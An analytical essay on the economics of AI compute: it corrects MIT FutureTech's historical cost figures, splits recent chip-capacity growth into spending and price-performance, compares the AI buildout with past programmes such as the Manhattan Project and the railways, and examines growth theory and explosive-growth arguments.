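MIT FutureTech's ENIAC figure is easy to reproduce. In nine years, or 2.8 × 10^8 seconds, one machine would have performed 1.4 × 10^11 operations. It cost $487,000 to build, and running it at 150 kilowatts and 2 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $237,000 for electricity. The total is $12.3 million in 2026 dollars, or about $0.000086 per operation. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost $8.6 × 10^21, which MIT FutureTech rounds to $9 × 10^21. Performing them in nine years would take 7 × 10^14 ENIACs, which would draw about 10^20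 watts, hundreds of times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

MIT FutureTech reports that the cost of computing fell "719 trillion-fold" between 1946 and 2012. Its own figures give about 7 × 10^11, or 719 billion, so the published number is 1,000 times too large. Its figure of a 114-fold fall from 2012 to 2026 is correct.

The cost of computing fell 1.51-fold a year in the 66 years before 2012 and 1.40-fold a year in the 14 years after. A tenfold gain took 5.6 years in the early period and 6.8 years in the later one, so hardware progress slowed only somewhat. MIT FutureTech contrasts the enormous early gain with "minimal efficiency gains" in the past decade, but the totals differ mainly because the early period was much longer.

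The later rate may still overstate the gain, because Titan's rating, like the K computer's, is for 64-bit numbers rather than 16-bit ones. Counting bits processed instead of operations cuts the gain since 2012 from 114-fold to about 28-fold, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes 9.6 years. Other inconsistencies are smaller. MIT FutureTech assumed that ENIAC ran at full capacity, which makes computing in 1946 look cheaper than it was. The H100 rental price includes the owner's profit, which makes computing in 2026 look more expensive than it is.

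None of these corrections changes the main result. In 1946 the run would have cost 70 million times today's world output. Without better hardware, an economy growing at 3% a year would need about 610 years to grow that much, and would then have to spend its entire output on the run. By 2012, better hardware had lowered the price enough for a large company to afford it. If world output also grew at 3% a year over the 80 years to 2026, it rose about tenfold, compared with 14 orders of magnitude for hardware.

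MIT FutureTech's comparison of hardware gains with growth in investment does not hold up. It uses investment growth rates of 1.5-fold a year from 1946 to 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since. Together, those rates would multiply spending by 3 × 10^20, so a $1 billion training run today would correspond to a budget of a few trillionths of a dollar in 1946. The rates look like growth in training compute, which already includes the gains from cheaper hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute used to train notable models since 2010, close to MIT FutureTech's later figure.

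The same doubt hangs over its projection that spending on training would exceed world output by 2040 if current growth continued, for which it gives no inputs. The date is easy to test:

years = log10(world output / cost of a run) / (log10 of yearly cost growth − log10 of yearly output growth)

MIT FutureTech's figures imply a world output of about $130 trillion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. For a $105 million run in 2026, the formula gives 6.09 / (0.544 − 0.013), or 11.5 years, so the cost of a training run would equal world output around 2038. Starting from a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost about $5 billion at the same price per FLOP, the date would be about 2035. If costs for the cheaper run grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would be 2042. The projection of 2040 is therefore reasonable, although its basis is unclear. Training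 budgets cannot keep growing at close to their present rate for another 20 years.

### How much of the recent growth came from spending

The world's computing capacity has recently grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted a trend to quarterly sales, which works because the stock grows at the same rate as sales once sales have grown at a steady rate for some time. The estimate leaves out depreciation and depends on the starting year. For Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI found growth of only 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

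Growth has since slowed. The capacity added each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT, and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before the sales figures include Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

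Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Spending rose fivefold in two years, while average performance per dollar rose 2.35-fold. Together, these increases mean that buyers bought nearly 12 times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2023, or 3.4-fold growth a year. The table below splits this growth, and the 2.5-fold trend since 2024, into the terms of the money identity. It assumes that world output grew by 3% a year and counts the rest of the increase in spending as a rise in the share of output spent on AI chips.

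| Factor | Yearly growth, 2023 to 2025 | Part of total | Yearly growth, trend since 2024 | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.53-fold | 35% | 1.49-fold | 44% |
| World output | 1.03-fold | 2% | 1.03-fold | 3% |
| Spending share | 2.18-fold | 63% | 1.63-fold | 53% |
| Capacity sold | 3.44-fold | 100% | 2.5-fold | 100% |

The parts are percentages of the orders of magnitude gained. They are approximate, especially in the right-hand columns, which combine a price-performance trend measured from 2023 to 2025 with a capacity trend that runs into 2026. But even with large errors, economic growth would account for only a very small part of the gain. A rising spending share accounts for more than half, and better hardware for most of the rest.

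The balance also shifted from year to year. In 2024 higher spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in capacity sold, because price-performance barely changed until mid-year. In 2025, after buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, that share fell to 43%. The result from a short series therefore depends heavily on where in a product cycle it begins. The hardware trend looks steadier over nine years. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also comes to 1.49-fold a year.

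Figures for individual companies overstate the role of spending, because the leading developers are taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the trend since 2024 implies that worldwide spending on chips is rising about 1.7-fold a year.

### How long the rates could last

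If the spending share grew 1.63-fold a year from 1% of output, it would reach its ceiling in about nine and a half years. After that, computing power would grow only through output and price-performance, which at their present rates would add 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, compared with a total of 0.40 today.

Historical data cannot show what limit, if any, price-performance will reach. The anonymous 2023 essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fitted prices since 1900 to a curve with a steadily shrinking doubling time, and projected that computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030. An ordinary exponential fitted to recent prices gave about tenfold. Both curves fit the past tolerably well, but after only seven years their projections differ by a factor of about 100. So far the lower projection is closer. The steeper curve had a doubling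 time of 0.93 years in 2023, which implied at least a 4.4-fold gain over two years, but the average chip sold improved 2.35-fold.

The series also do not include the research effort that kept prices falling. That effort has grown enormously, so a steady rate of price decline in the past could have depended on an increase in effort that cannot continue.

For very large gaps, the time needed depends heavily on how fast computing prices are assumed to fall. At MIT FutureTech's price for 2026, the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor would cost about $10^23, roughly 12 times what a 10^26 FLOP run would have cost in 1946. Prices would have to fall by 11 orders of magnitude to reduce that cost to $1 trillion. This would take 34 years at the fastest pace Nordhaus found for any decade, 64 years at Epoch AI's current rate, and 176 years at the slowest pace AI Impacts found for GPUs. All three estimates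 assume that hardware can become 10^11 times more cost-effective, and no price series provides evidence on whether it can.

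## Case studies of very large investment programmes

No society has spent anywhere near its whole output on a single purpose. Past programmes show how large a share societies have managed to spend and how long they sustained it.

### Shares of output in past programmes

Some famous programmes took a smaller share of US output than their reputation suggests. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) put the peak cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4% of US output. NASA took about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. The same shares of US output in 2025 were $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

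The great infrastructure booms took a larger share of output and lasted longer. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares several of them with today's spending on AI. Its March draft put American investment in electrification at 1.1% of output from 1905 to 1925, and in the interstate highways at 1.6% from 1956 to 1973. The September version puts railways at 2.24% from 1870 to 1890 and telecommunications at 1.10% from 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The March draft had telecommunications at 0.8%, so these estimates can change by more than a third between drafts.

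*Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimates that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996. US output over those 57 years totalled roughly $215 trillion in the same dollars, so the programme used about 2.5% of it.

War has pushed the share far higher. The investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts US military spending at 37.8% of output in 1944. It had been about 2% in 1940. It stayed above a third for about three years and fell quickly after the war.

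| Programme | Period | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | peak year | 0.4% |
| NASA during Apollo | peak year | 0.8% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 average | 1.1% |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 average | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 average | 1.6% |
| Railways | 1870–1890 average | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1940–1996 average | about 2.5% |
| AI buildout, projected | 2025–2032 average | 3.6% |
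| Railways | peak year | 6.0% |
| Second World War | 1944 | 37.8% |

The comparison is rough. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that the historical figures are calculated on different bases and that the railway figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes the equipment inside the buildings, which is about two-thirds of the cost. Without it, the AI buildout would average about 1.2% of output, roughly half the railways' share. AI spending is therefore a record only if the comparison includes equipment for AI but not for railways, or if it includes equipment for both and the railway equipment cost less than the current gap between the two figures.

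### The AI buildout from 2025 to 2032

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection starts from a single campus with 200 megawatts of power. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of that, which leaves 167 megawatts for computers. One of Nvidia's GB300 racks, a cabinet of 72 chips, draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus has room for some 1,170 racks. Its cost has three parts:

- $2.2 billion for the data centre itself, at $11 million per megawatt;
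- $0.4 billion for substations, transmission lines and the grid connection;
- $5.6 billion for computing equipment, most of it racks at about $4 million each.

The total is $8.2 billion for 200 megawatts, or $41 billion per gigawatt. The campus would hold about 84,000 chips, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. That is equivalent to 210,000 H100s at $39,000 each, somewhat less than the $50,000 at New Carlisle.

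To estimate how much capacity companies will build, the March draft used announced and planned projects and arrived at up to 200 gigawatts by 2032, on top of about 50 gigawatts already installed and 36 under construction. In the September model, 183 of 527 gigawatts of possible projects are completed by 2032, 117 are completed later and 227 are never completed. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion. The published total for 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion is spent by the end of 2032 on projects that open later, and covers a little under 60% of their full cost.

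US output was about $30.5 trillion in 2025. If it grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, as the March draft assumed, it will total $291 trillion over the eight years. The $10.3 trillion is 3.5% of that, close to the 3.63% that Van Nieuwerburgh reports. The weakest input is the number of gigawatts, because the model drops more than two-fifths of the possible projects and nobody can know the right fraction in advance. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve, found that plans for future data centres already exceeded $1 trillion in the autumn of 2025, but such plans commit their owners to very little.

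Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, objects in *How Has AI Changed The Economy?* (2026) to treating the result as a measurement, because six of the eight years are forecasts. This is a fair objection to the comparison with railways, which were actually built. Spending so far is below the projected average, though it is rising quickly.

*Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026) puts AI investment by the largest cloud companies at $235 billion in 2024 and $431 billion in 2025, with $775 billion planned for 2026. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion in the whole year. They would have to spend an average of about $190 billion a quarter for the rest of the year to reach that total.

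Spending of $431 billion equals 1.4% of US output, and $775 billion equals 2.4%. If we treat these companies' spending as the whole buildout, it must average about $1.5 trillion a year, or 4% of output, over the six years from 2027 for the projection to come true.

Other figures for 2027 are lower. Newton reports only that the companies expect to spend more than in 2026. Epoch AI uses perhaps $1 trillion as a starting point for worldwide AI investment that year. Morgan Stanley projected in 2025 that data centres for the large cloud companies would require about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028. Subtracting Newton's figures for the first two years leaves $1.7 trillion for the last two, or $850 billion a year, which is hardly more than the companies plan to spend in 2026. Morgan Stanley's projection predates those plans and is probably too low, but these figures still suggest that 3.6% is a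 high scenario.

Even in this scenario, computing capacity would grow more slowly than it does now. AI chips needed 30 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Adding 183 gigawatts by 2032 would multiply that about sevenfold, or 1.3-fold a year. If chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, capacity would grow a little under twofold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold now. Other countries will build data centres too, but the United States has most of the present capacity, so including them would probably not change the result much.

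The spending has added much less to American output than its size suggests. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare output with and without the data centres. It found that they had raised output by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The rise in share prices that came with the buildout brought the total to about 0.6%. These figures leave out any productivity gains from AI itself. The world as a whole cannot import, so a worldwide programme of this relative size would have to take its engineers, materials and electricity from other uses.

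### How the financing is changing

Until recently, the large cloud companies paid for data centres out of their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. West cites Morgan Stanley, which expects the companies to generate only about half of the nearly $3 trillion they spend through 2028.

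Outside investors supply the rest through leases, joint ventures, private loans and bonds backed by rents. For example, Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, a data centre of about two gigawatts being built for its use, to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 towards a total cost of about $30 billion. That is about $15 billion per gigawatt, close to the $13 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs without its computing equipment. The loan therefore appears to pay for the buildings and power supply but not the chips, which must still be bought.

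Meta will rent the site under five four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any lease, but must then make up the difference if the property sells for less than a guaranteed value. Under US accounting rules, neither the later leases nor the guarantee appears among Meta's debts, although Meta is certain to pay for one or the other. The bonds pay 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta pays on its own borrowing, which adds over $5 billion in interest over their life.

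The rating agency Moody's counted $970 billion of lease commitments across the large cloud companies, of which $660 billion did not appear on balance sheets. Such deals let the companies invest more than they earn, but make that investment depend on lenders' confidence that demand for AI will last. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that earlier booms, in railways and telecommunications, often ended in financial stress when demand fell short. Average investment can stay high despite such episodes. Private investors sustained railway spending of 2% of output for two decades, though there is no comparable precedent for 10%.

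### An "AI Manhattan Project"

A government could take over some of this risk. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Berg and Ho asked how large a training run such a programme could carry out by the end of 2027 if its funding matched NASA's peak share of US economic output and it could pool the country's AI chips.

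Their first calculation starts from the money. It runs as follows:

1. The programme spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of that goes on hardware.
2. Price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year. The three years' spending therefore counts as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or 3.99, years at the first year's prices, which makes $779 billion of hardware.
3. At 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, this buys 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, equal to about 17 million H100s.
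4. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, at 40% of peak speed. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed.

The product is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

The second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho estimated that AI hardware in the United States was worth $99 billion in mid-2025, after depreciation, and projected that buyers would add about $230 billion a year. The total would reach 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. With the same running time, speed and precision as before, these chips would perform 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which matches the article's headline of 2 × 10^29. In the text, Berg and Ho give 3 × 10^29 for this calculation, but that would require the chips to run at 64% of their peak speed.

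Such a run would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Berg and Ho estimate that it would come about two years ahead of the existing trend, with pooling the chips accounting for about one of those years. They warn that developers might need the time anyway to do smaller trial runs before a thousandfold jump in scale. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when a government most wanted them.

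Berg and Ho's estimate of the electricity is too low. They start from a server with eight H100s that draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. For 27 million chips, with 10% added for cooling and other overheads, that comes to 38 gigawatts. More efficient chips cut this by about half, to 18.5 gigawatts. They then multiply by 0.4, the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in training, to get 7.4 gigawatts. But a chip that runs at 40% of its peak speed because it is waiting for data still draws most of its full power.

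As a check, OpenAI's average of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent implies that 27 million would need 30 gigawatts. The ratio for Colossus 2, which has newer chips, implies about 23 gigawatts before cooling. Berg and Ho found 7.4 gigawatts manageable because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power stations in 2027. The programme's 18 to 30 gigawatts is two to three times that planned capacity, so electricity could well limit it after all. Spreading the run over several regions would help but would not reduce the total power needed.

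Private companies have meanwhile exceeded the scenario's spending without a national programme. The five largest cloud companies spent more in 2025 than NASA's peak share would provide, and they expect to spend more in 2026 than the $732 billion that the scenario allows over three years. The world's stock of AI chips passed 27 million H100-equivalents during 2026. A government could still concentrate this computing power, since many companies own the chips and use them for many purposes.

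The most aggressive scenario in *The AI Power Surge*, by the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), has $2.35 trillion of investment by 2030 and a total of 7 × 10^30 FLOP. That is 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the same as New Carlisle's hardware would yield if it ran at full speed for five years.

### Why money turns into compute slowly

Buyers of small amounts of compute can rent it within hours. Larger amounts need new buildings, then new power stations, then new chip factories, and each takes longer than the last. Epoch AI estimated these lead times for a single AI developer:

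| What limits the expansion | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Re-equipping a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

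From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises by four orders of magnitude and the lead time by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Some projects are faster or slower than the table's lead times. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will need four to five years.

Chip factories are the slowest part. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the machines that print the finest circuits, and it delivers them 12 to 18 months after an order. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expected its Arizona factory to take about three years to build, not counting permits. American car makers switched to making tanks and aircraft within months in 1942, but no large civilian industry could switch to making advanced chips in the same way.

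Lead times matter more because investors proceed in steps, and the longer each expansion takes, the later they learn whether to continue. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and manufacturers reacted with disbelief. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next one.

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the value was growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that at that pace it would reach $1 trillion in 5.3 years, around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035. Adding one year for each of the 1.8 orders of magnitude between $15 billion and $1 trillion would give only 2032, but Epoch AI let the delays accumulate from one order of magnitude to the next. The delay per order of magnitude is uncertain. Epoch AI's main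 estimate is a year, but it mentions eight months elsewhere and considers four plausible.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and it expects its data centres to reach at least ten gigawatts in 2027. Much of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share cannot keep rising for long.

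In an earlier study of whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, with electricity and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits. Berg and Ho proposed a run of that size for 2027, so their national programme could gain at most about three years.

By 2026 a lack of electricity was delaying projects that had money and chips. Hall (2026), in *Bottlenecked*, lists access to power, equipment, skilled labour and permits among the constraints slowing American data centres. The 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh projects would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now. Phenomenal World (2026) cites projections that total US peak demand will grow by 103 to 197 gigawatts by 2030.

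In June 2026 the federal energy regulator approved a reform meant to cut the time for a grid connection from several years to about 90 days, but AEI's *AI infrastructure is a new asset class* notes that the reform neither speeds up permits for transmission lines nor adds power stations. Straus cites a study in which data centres connected three to five years sooner if they supplied some of their own power and relied on it when the grid was under strain.

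Delays of this length determine what a developer can do by 2030, but they hardly affect a programme that lasts a century, which would lose only a twentieth of its time if it waited five years for its first chip factories.

### How much further the share could rise

The world's AI investment is about 1% of world output, which equals roughly 3% of US output. The 3% figure overstates the American effort because it compares worldwide spending with one country's output. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4% for early 2026 is lower because it includes only investment located in the United States and, for computer purchases, only the amount above the pre-2023 trend. The table shows how many orders of magnitude a programme could gain by raising the share from 3% or 1% to the levels that past programmes reached.

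| Share reached | Gain from 3% | Gain from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as for nuclear weapons over 57 years | none | 0.4 |
| 6%, as for railways in their peak year | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 38%, as in 1944 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Only the first row of the table has a precedent that lasted for generations. Total mobilisation would increase computing power by one to two orders of magnitude, but the gap to the evolution anchor is 11 orders of magnitude.

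Suppose the world spent 38% of its output on compute for five years. With world output at $130 trillion a year, that is $49 trillion a year, enough to buy nearly a billion H100-equivalents annually at $50,000 each. This assumes a constant price, although such demand would probably raise it. After five years the world would own 4.9 billion H100-equivalents, more than 100 times today's stock. Running at peak speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP a year, 8.8 orders of magnitude below the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor. They would also draw 5.4 terawatts, about one and a half times the world's current electricity generation.

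Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, whereas railway embankments and tunnels from the 1870s still carry trains. A country that spends 2.24% of its output on durable railways for 21 years ends up with assets that cost nearly half a year's output. If it spent the same share on chips that last five years, it would never own working hardware that cost more than about 11% of a year's output, and it would have to keep spending at the same rate to stay at that level.

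## Economic theory of growth, saving and waiting

A project that lasts for generations can save its money and buy better hardware later, instead of buying chips that soon wear out. The gain depends on how fast the savings grow and how fast hardware improves.

### When to buy

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), astronomers at the University of Arizona, asked when it pays to postpone a long calculation. Suppose a fixed budget buys a computer that would need N months for the job, and the speed that this budget buys doubles every 18 months. Someone who waits s months before buying will finish after:

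s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

A longer wait delays the start of a calculation but shortens the computing time. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's hardware should start at once. For a longer one, the total time is smallest when the computing time is 18 / ln 2 months, or about 26 months. The best wait is therefore 26 × ln(N/26) months, where N is the number of months the calculation would take on today's hardware. If it would take 41.2 months today, it should wait a year. It then takes 26 months and finishes about three months sooner than if it had started immediately.

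The paper took two days to write and is partly a joke, but other astronomers used the result. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 account of a purpose-built parallel computer, cites the 26-month rule and notes that processors had become four times faster since the builders finished their machine.

The 26 months is the time hardware takes to improve by a factor of e, about 2.7. At the more recent pace of 1.35-fold a year, this takes 3.3 years. At peak speed, the AI chips of autumn 2026 would need 7.7 × 10^10 years to perform the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor. Under the rule, the best plan is to wait about 80 years, replace all the chips at the same total cost and run the new ones for 3.3 years. This plan depends on hardware continuing to improve as forecast. *Simulations* (2012), which restates the rule, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If hardware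 stopped improving after 30 years, the last 50 years of waiting would gain nothing.

Money can also earn interest while it waits. Take a project with a fixed sum to spend and a deadline T years away. Its savings grow at rate r and price-performance grows at rate g. Both are continuous rates, so 3% a year is close to 0.03, and 1.35-fold a year is ln 1.35, or 0.30. If the project buys its hardware in year s and runs it until the deadline, then:

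compute ∝ e^((r + g)s) × (T − s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best running time:

T − s = 1 / (r + g)

With these rates the answer is 1/0.33, or about three years, so a project with a century available should buy its hardware in year 97. By then interest would have multiplied its savings 18-fold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Price-performance would have improved by 12.6 orders of magnitude if the trend had lasted that long, so almost all the benefit of waiting comes from better hardware.

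If price-performance stops improving, g is zero and the formula gives a running time of about 33 years. Chips do not last that long, so the best time to buy depends on their lifetime. If they work for five years, it is five years before the deadline. Over a century, waiting would then add 1.2 orders of magnitude, all of it from interest.

### What a century of saving adds

A society is more likely to set aside part of its output every year than to start with one large sum. If output grows at 3% a year and the share stays constant, the early contributions are much smaller than the late ones. Without interest, a century of contributions adds up to this multiple of the last one:

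1 + 1/1.03 + 1/1.03^2 + … + 1/1.03^99 = 32.5

That is a gain of 1.5 orders of magnitude over spending only the final year's money. Saving for longer hardly helps, because the sum of the series never exceeds 34.3, even if it goes on for ever. The table compares this with other ways of using the same contributions.

| Use of the contributions | Compute, as a multiple of what the last year's money buys | Orders of magnitude |
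|---|---|---|
| Buy every year while hardware improves 1.35-fold a year | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Buy every year at constant price-performance | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| Save without interest and buy at the end | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| Save at 3% interest and buy at the end | 100 | 2.0 |
| Save at 5% interest and buy at the end | 301 | 2.5 |

When hardware is improving quickly, machines bought in the last few years do most of the computing, and the contributions of earlier generations add almost nothing unless someone saves them.

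Saved money, however, is only a claim on future output. A fund that received 1% of output each year for a century, without interest, would hold 32% of the final year's output. Spending it all that year on chips would take about a third of the economy's production, slightly less than the share the United States devoted to the military in 1944. A fund that received more than about 3% could not spend everything in one year, because it would hold more than the world produces in that time. Pooled saving and a higher spending share are therefore partly the same gain, and a projection that includes both in full counts the overlap twice. The world as a whole can save only by building things that make later production easier, such as power stations and chip factories.

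If price-performance stays constant, a century of 3% growth adds 1.3 orders of magnitude to yearly spending, and pooling the yearly contributions from the whole century adds another 1.5. The total of 2.8 orders of magnitude is about a quarter of the gap to the evolution anchor. Output would have to become many orders of magnitude larger to close the rest without better hardware.

### Research effort and economic growth

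The world economy has grown about 3% a year since 1900, as Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Extending that rate for 860 years, as the earlier estimate for the evolution anchor did, assumes that whatever causes growth will continue. In standard economic models, giving each worker more machines brings smaller and smaller gains, so long-run growth in income per person has to come from better technology. Semi-endogenous growth theory treats technology as the product of research and assumes that ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write it in this form:

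growth rate of productivity ∝ (research effort)^λ × (productivity)^(−φ)

The second factor slows growth as productivity rises. If research effort grows at a steady rate n, productivity growth settles at (λ/φ) × n. For the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, so research effort must grow 3% a year to keep productivity growing at 1%. If effort stops growing, productivity still rises, but more and more slowly. If λ is one, making the economy ten times as productive would take about 1,300 times as much research as people have ever done.

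The estimate of 0.32 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which also covers computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors in a given area now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the number of researchers grew by 6% to 7% a year, about twice as fast as the world economy. Economic growth paid for the extra researchers, and was therefore partly responsible for the steady improvement in hardware.

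Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an earlier version of the study, finds its estimate of a 25-fold increase in research effort unsurprising. Chip density had already doubled 25 times, making chips 32 million times as dense, so a 25-fold increase in the effort needed for the next doubling seems modest. On these figures, each tenfold increase in research effort came with a more than 100,000-fold increase in density. In the economy as a whole, the same increase in effort would only roughly double productivity. Chip research has been remarkably productive, but it has still required growing effort.

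Research effort cannot keep growing at 6% or 7% a year if people have to supply it, because chip research would eventually employ everyone. If chip researchers became a constant share of a workforce that grows 1% a year, progress would settle at about 15% of its former pace, and a tenfold gain in price-performance would take about 50 years instead of 7.7. This assumes that price-performance responds to research in the same way as density.

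A similar slowdown would affect the whole economy. Davidson's full study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), gives semi-endogenous theory about a 75% chance of explaining the steady growth of the past century. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably, so under this theory growth in income per person will slow too. Davidson examined a rival model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms absorb the extra research effort and growth stays exponential. He found two of its implications implausible: that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that output would become infinite in a finite time if a government banned new firms.

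Assuming steady 3% growth for centuries is therefore optimistic if only people do research, but 3% might be far too low if machines do it.

### The case for explosive growth

Davidson calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output grows tenfold every 8.8 years, almost as fast as price-performance has been improving. Growth sustained at that rate could close the gap to the evolution anchor in about 96 years, even if hardware did not improve.

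The historical argument for such growth is that growth has sped up before. Davidson estimates that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. For most of that time, higher output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output further. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke this loop. AI that could do people's jobs would restore the loop, because higher output could then pay for more machine workers. The economist David Roodman fitted a curve to output since 10,000 BC, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson does not trust this curve unless such AI arrives, because it assumes that higher output still leads to more people.

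In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, if machines do all the work, output depends on ideas and on the stock of machines raised to a power β. Ideas add 0.32 to the exponent, so doubling every input multiplies output by 2^(β + 0.32). Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than one, so β must be above 0.68. A second identical set of factories and machine workers should produce as much as the first, which suggests that β is close to one as long as land and energy are plentiful.

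They also show that growth could become explosive without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. In this model, an AI worker must cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output that the economy invests. They assume that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and that a dollar buys 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which gives a cost of $15,000 per worker. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country.

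But $15,000 pays for only one year of work, whereas in the model it buys a worker who lasts. With hardware that lasts three years, as they assume, the worker costs $45,000 and the required investment rate rises to 43%. If Epoch AI's trend has held, chips have become roughly three times as cost-effective since 2023, which about cancels this correction. If a brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s instead, the price is again ten times higher and the argument fails at today's prices. There are also still few machine workers. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, all the AI chips of autumn 2026 could run about 42 million, a little over 1% of the world's workforce.

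The result does not depend on one model. Trammell and Korinek reviewed a range of models and found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, but automating research alone might not.

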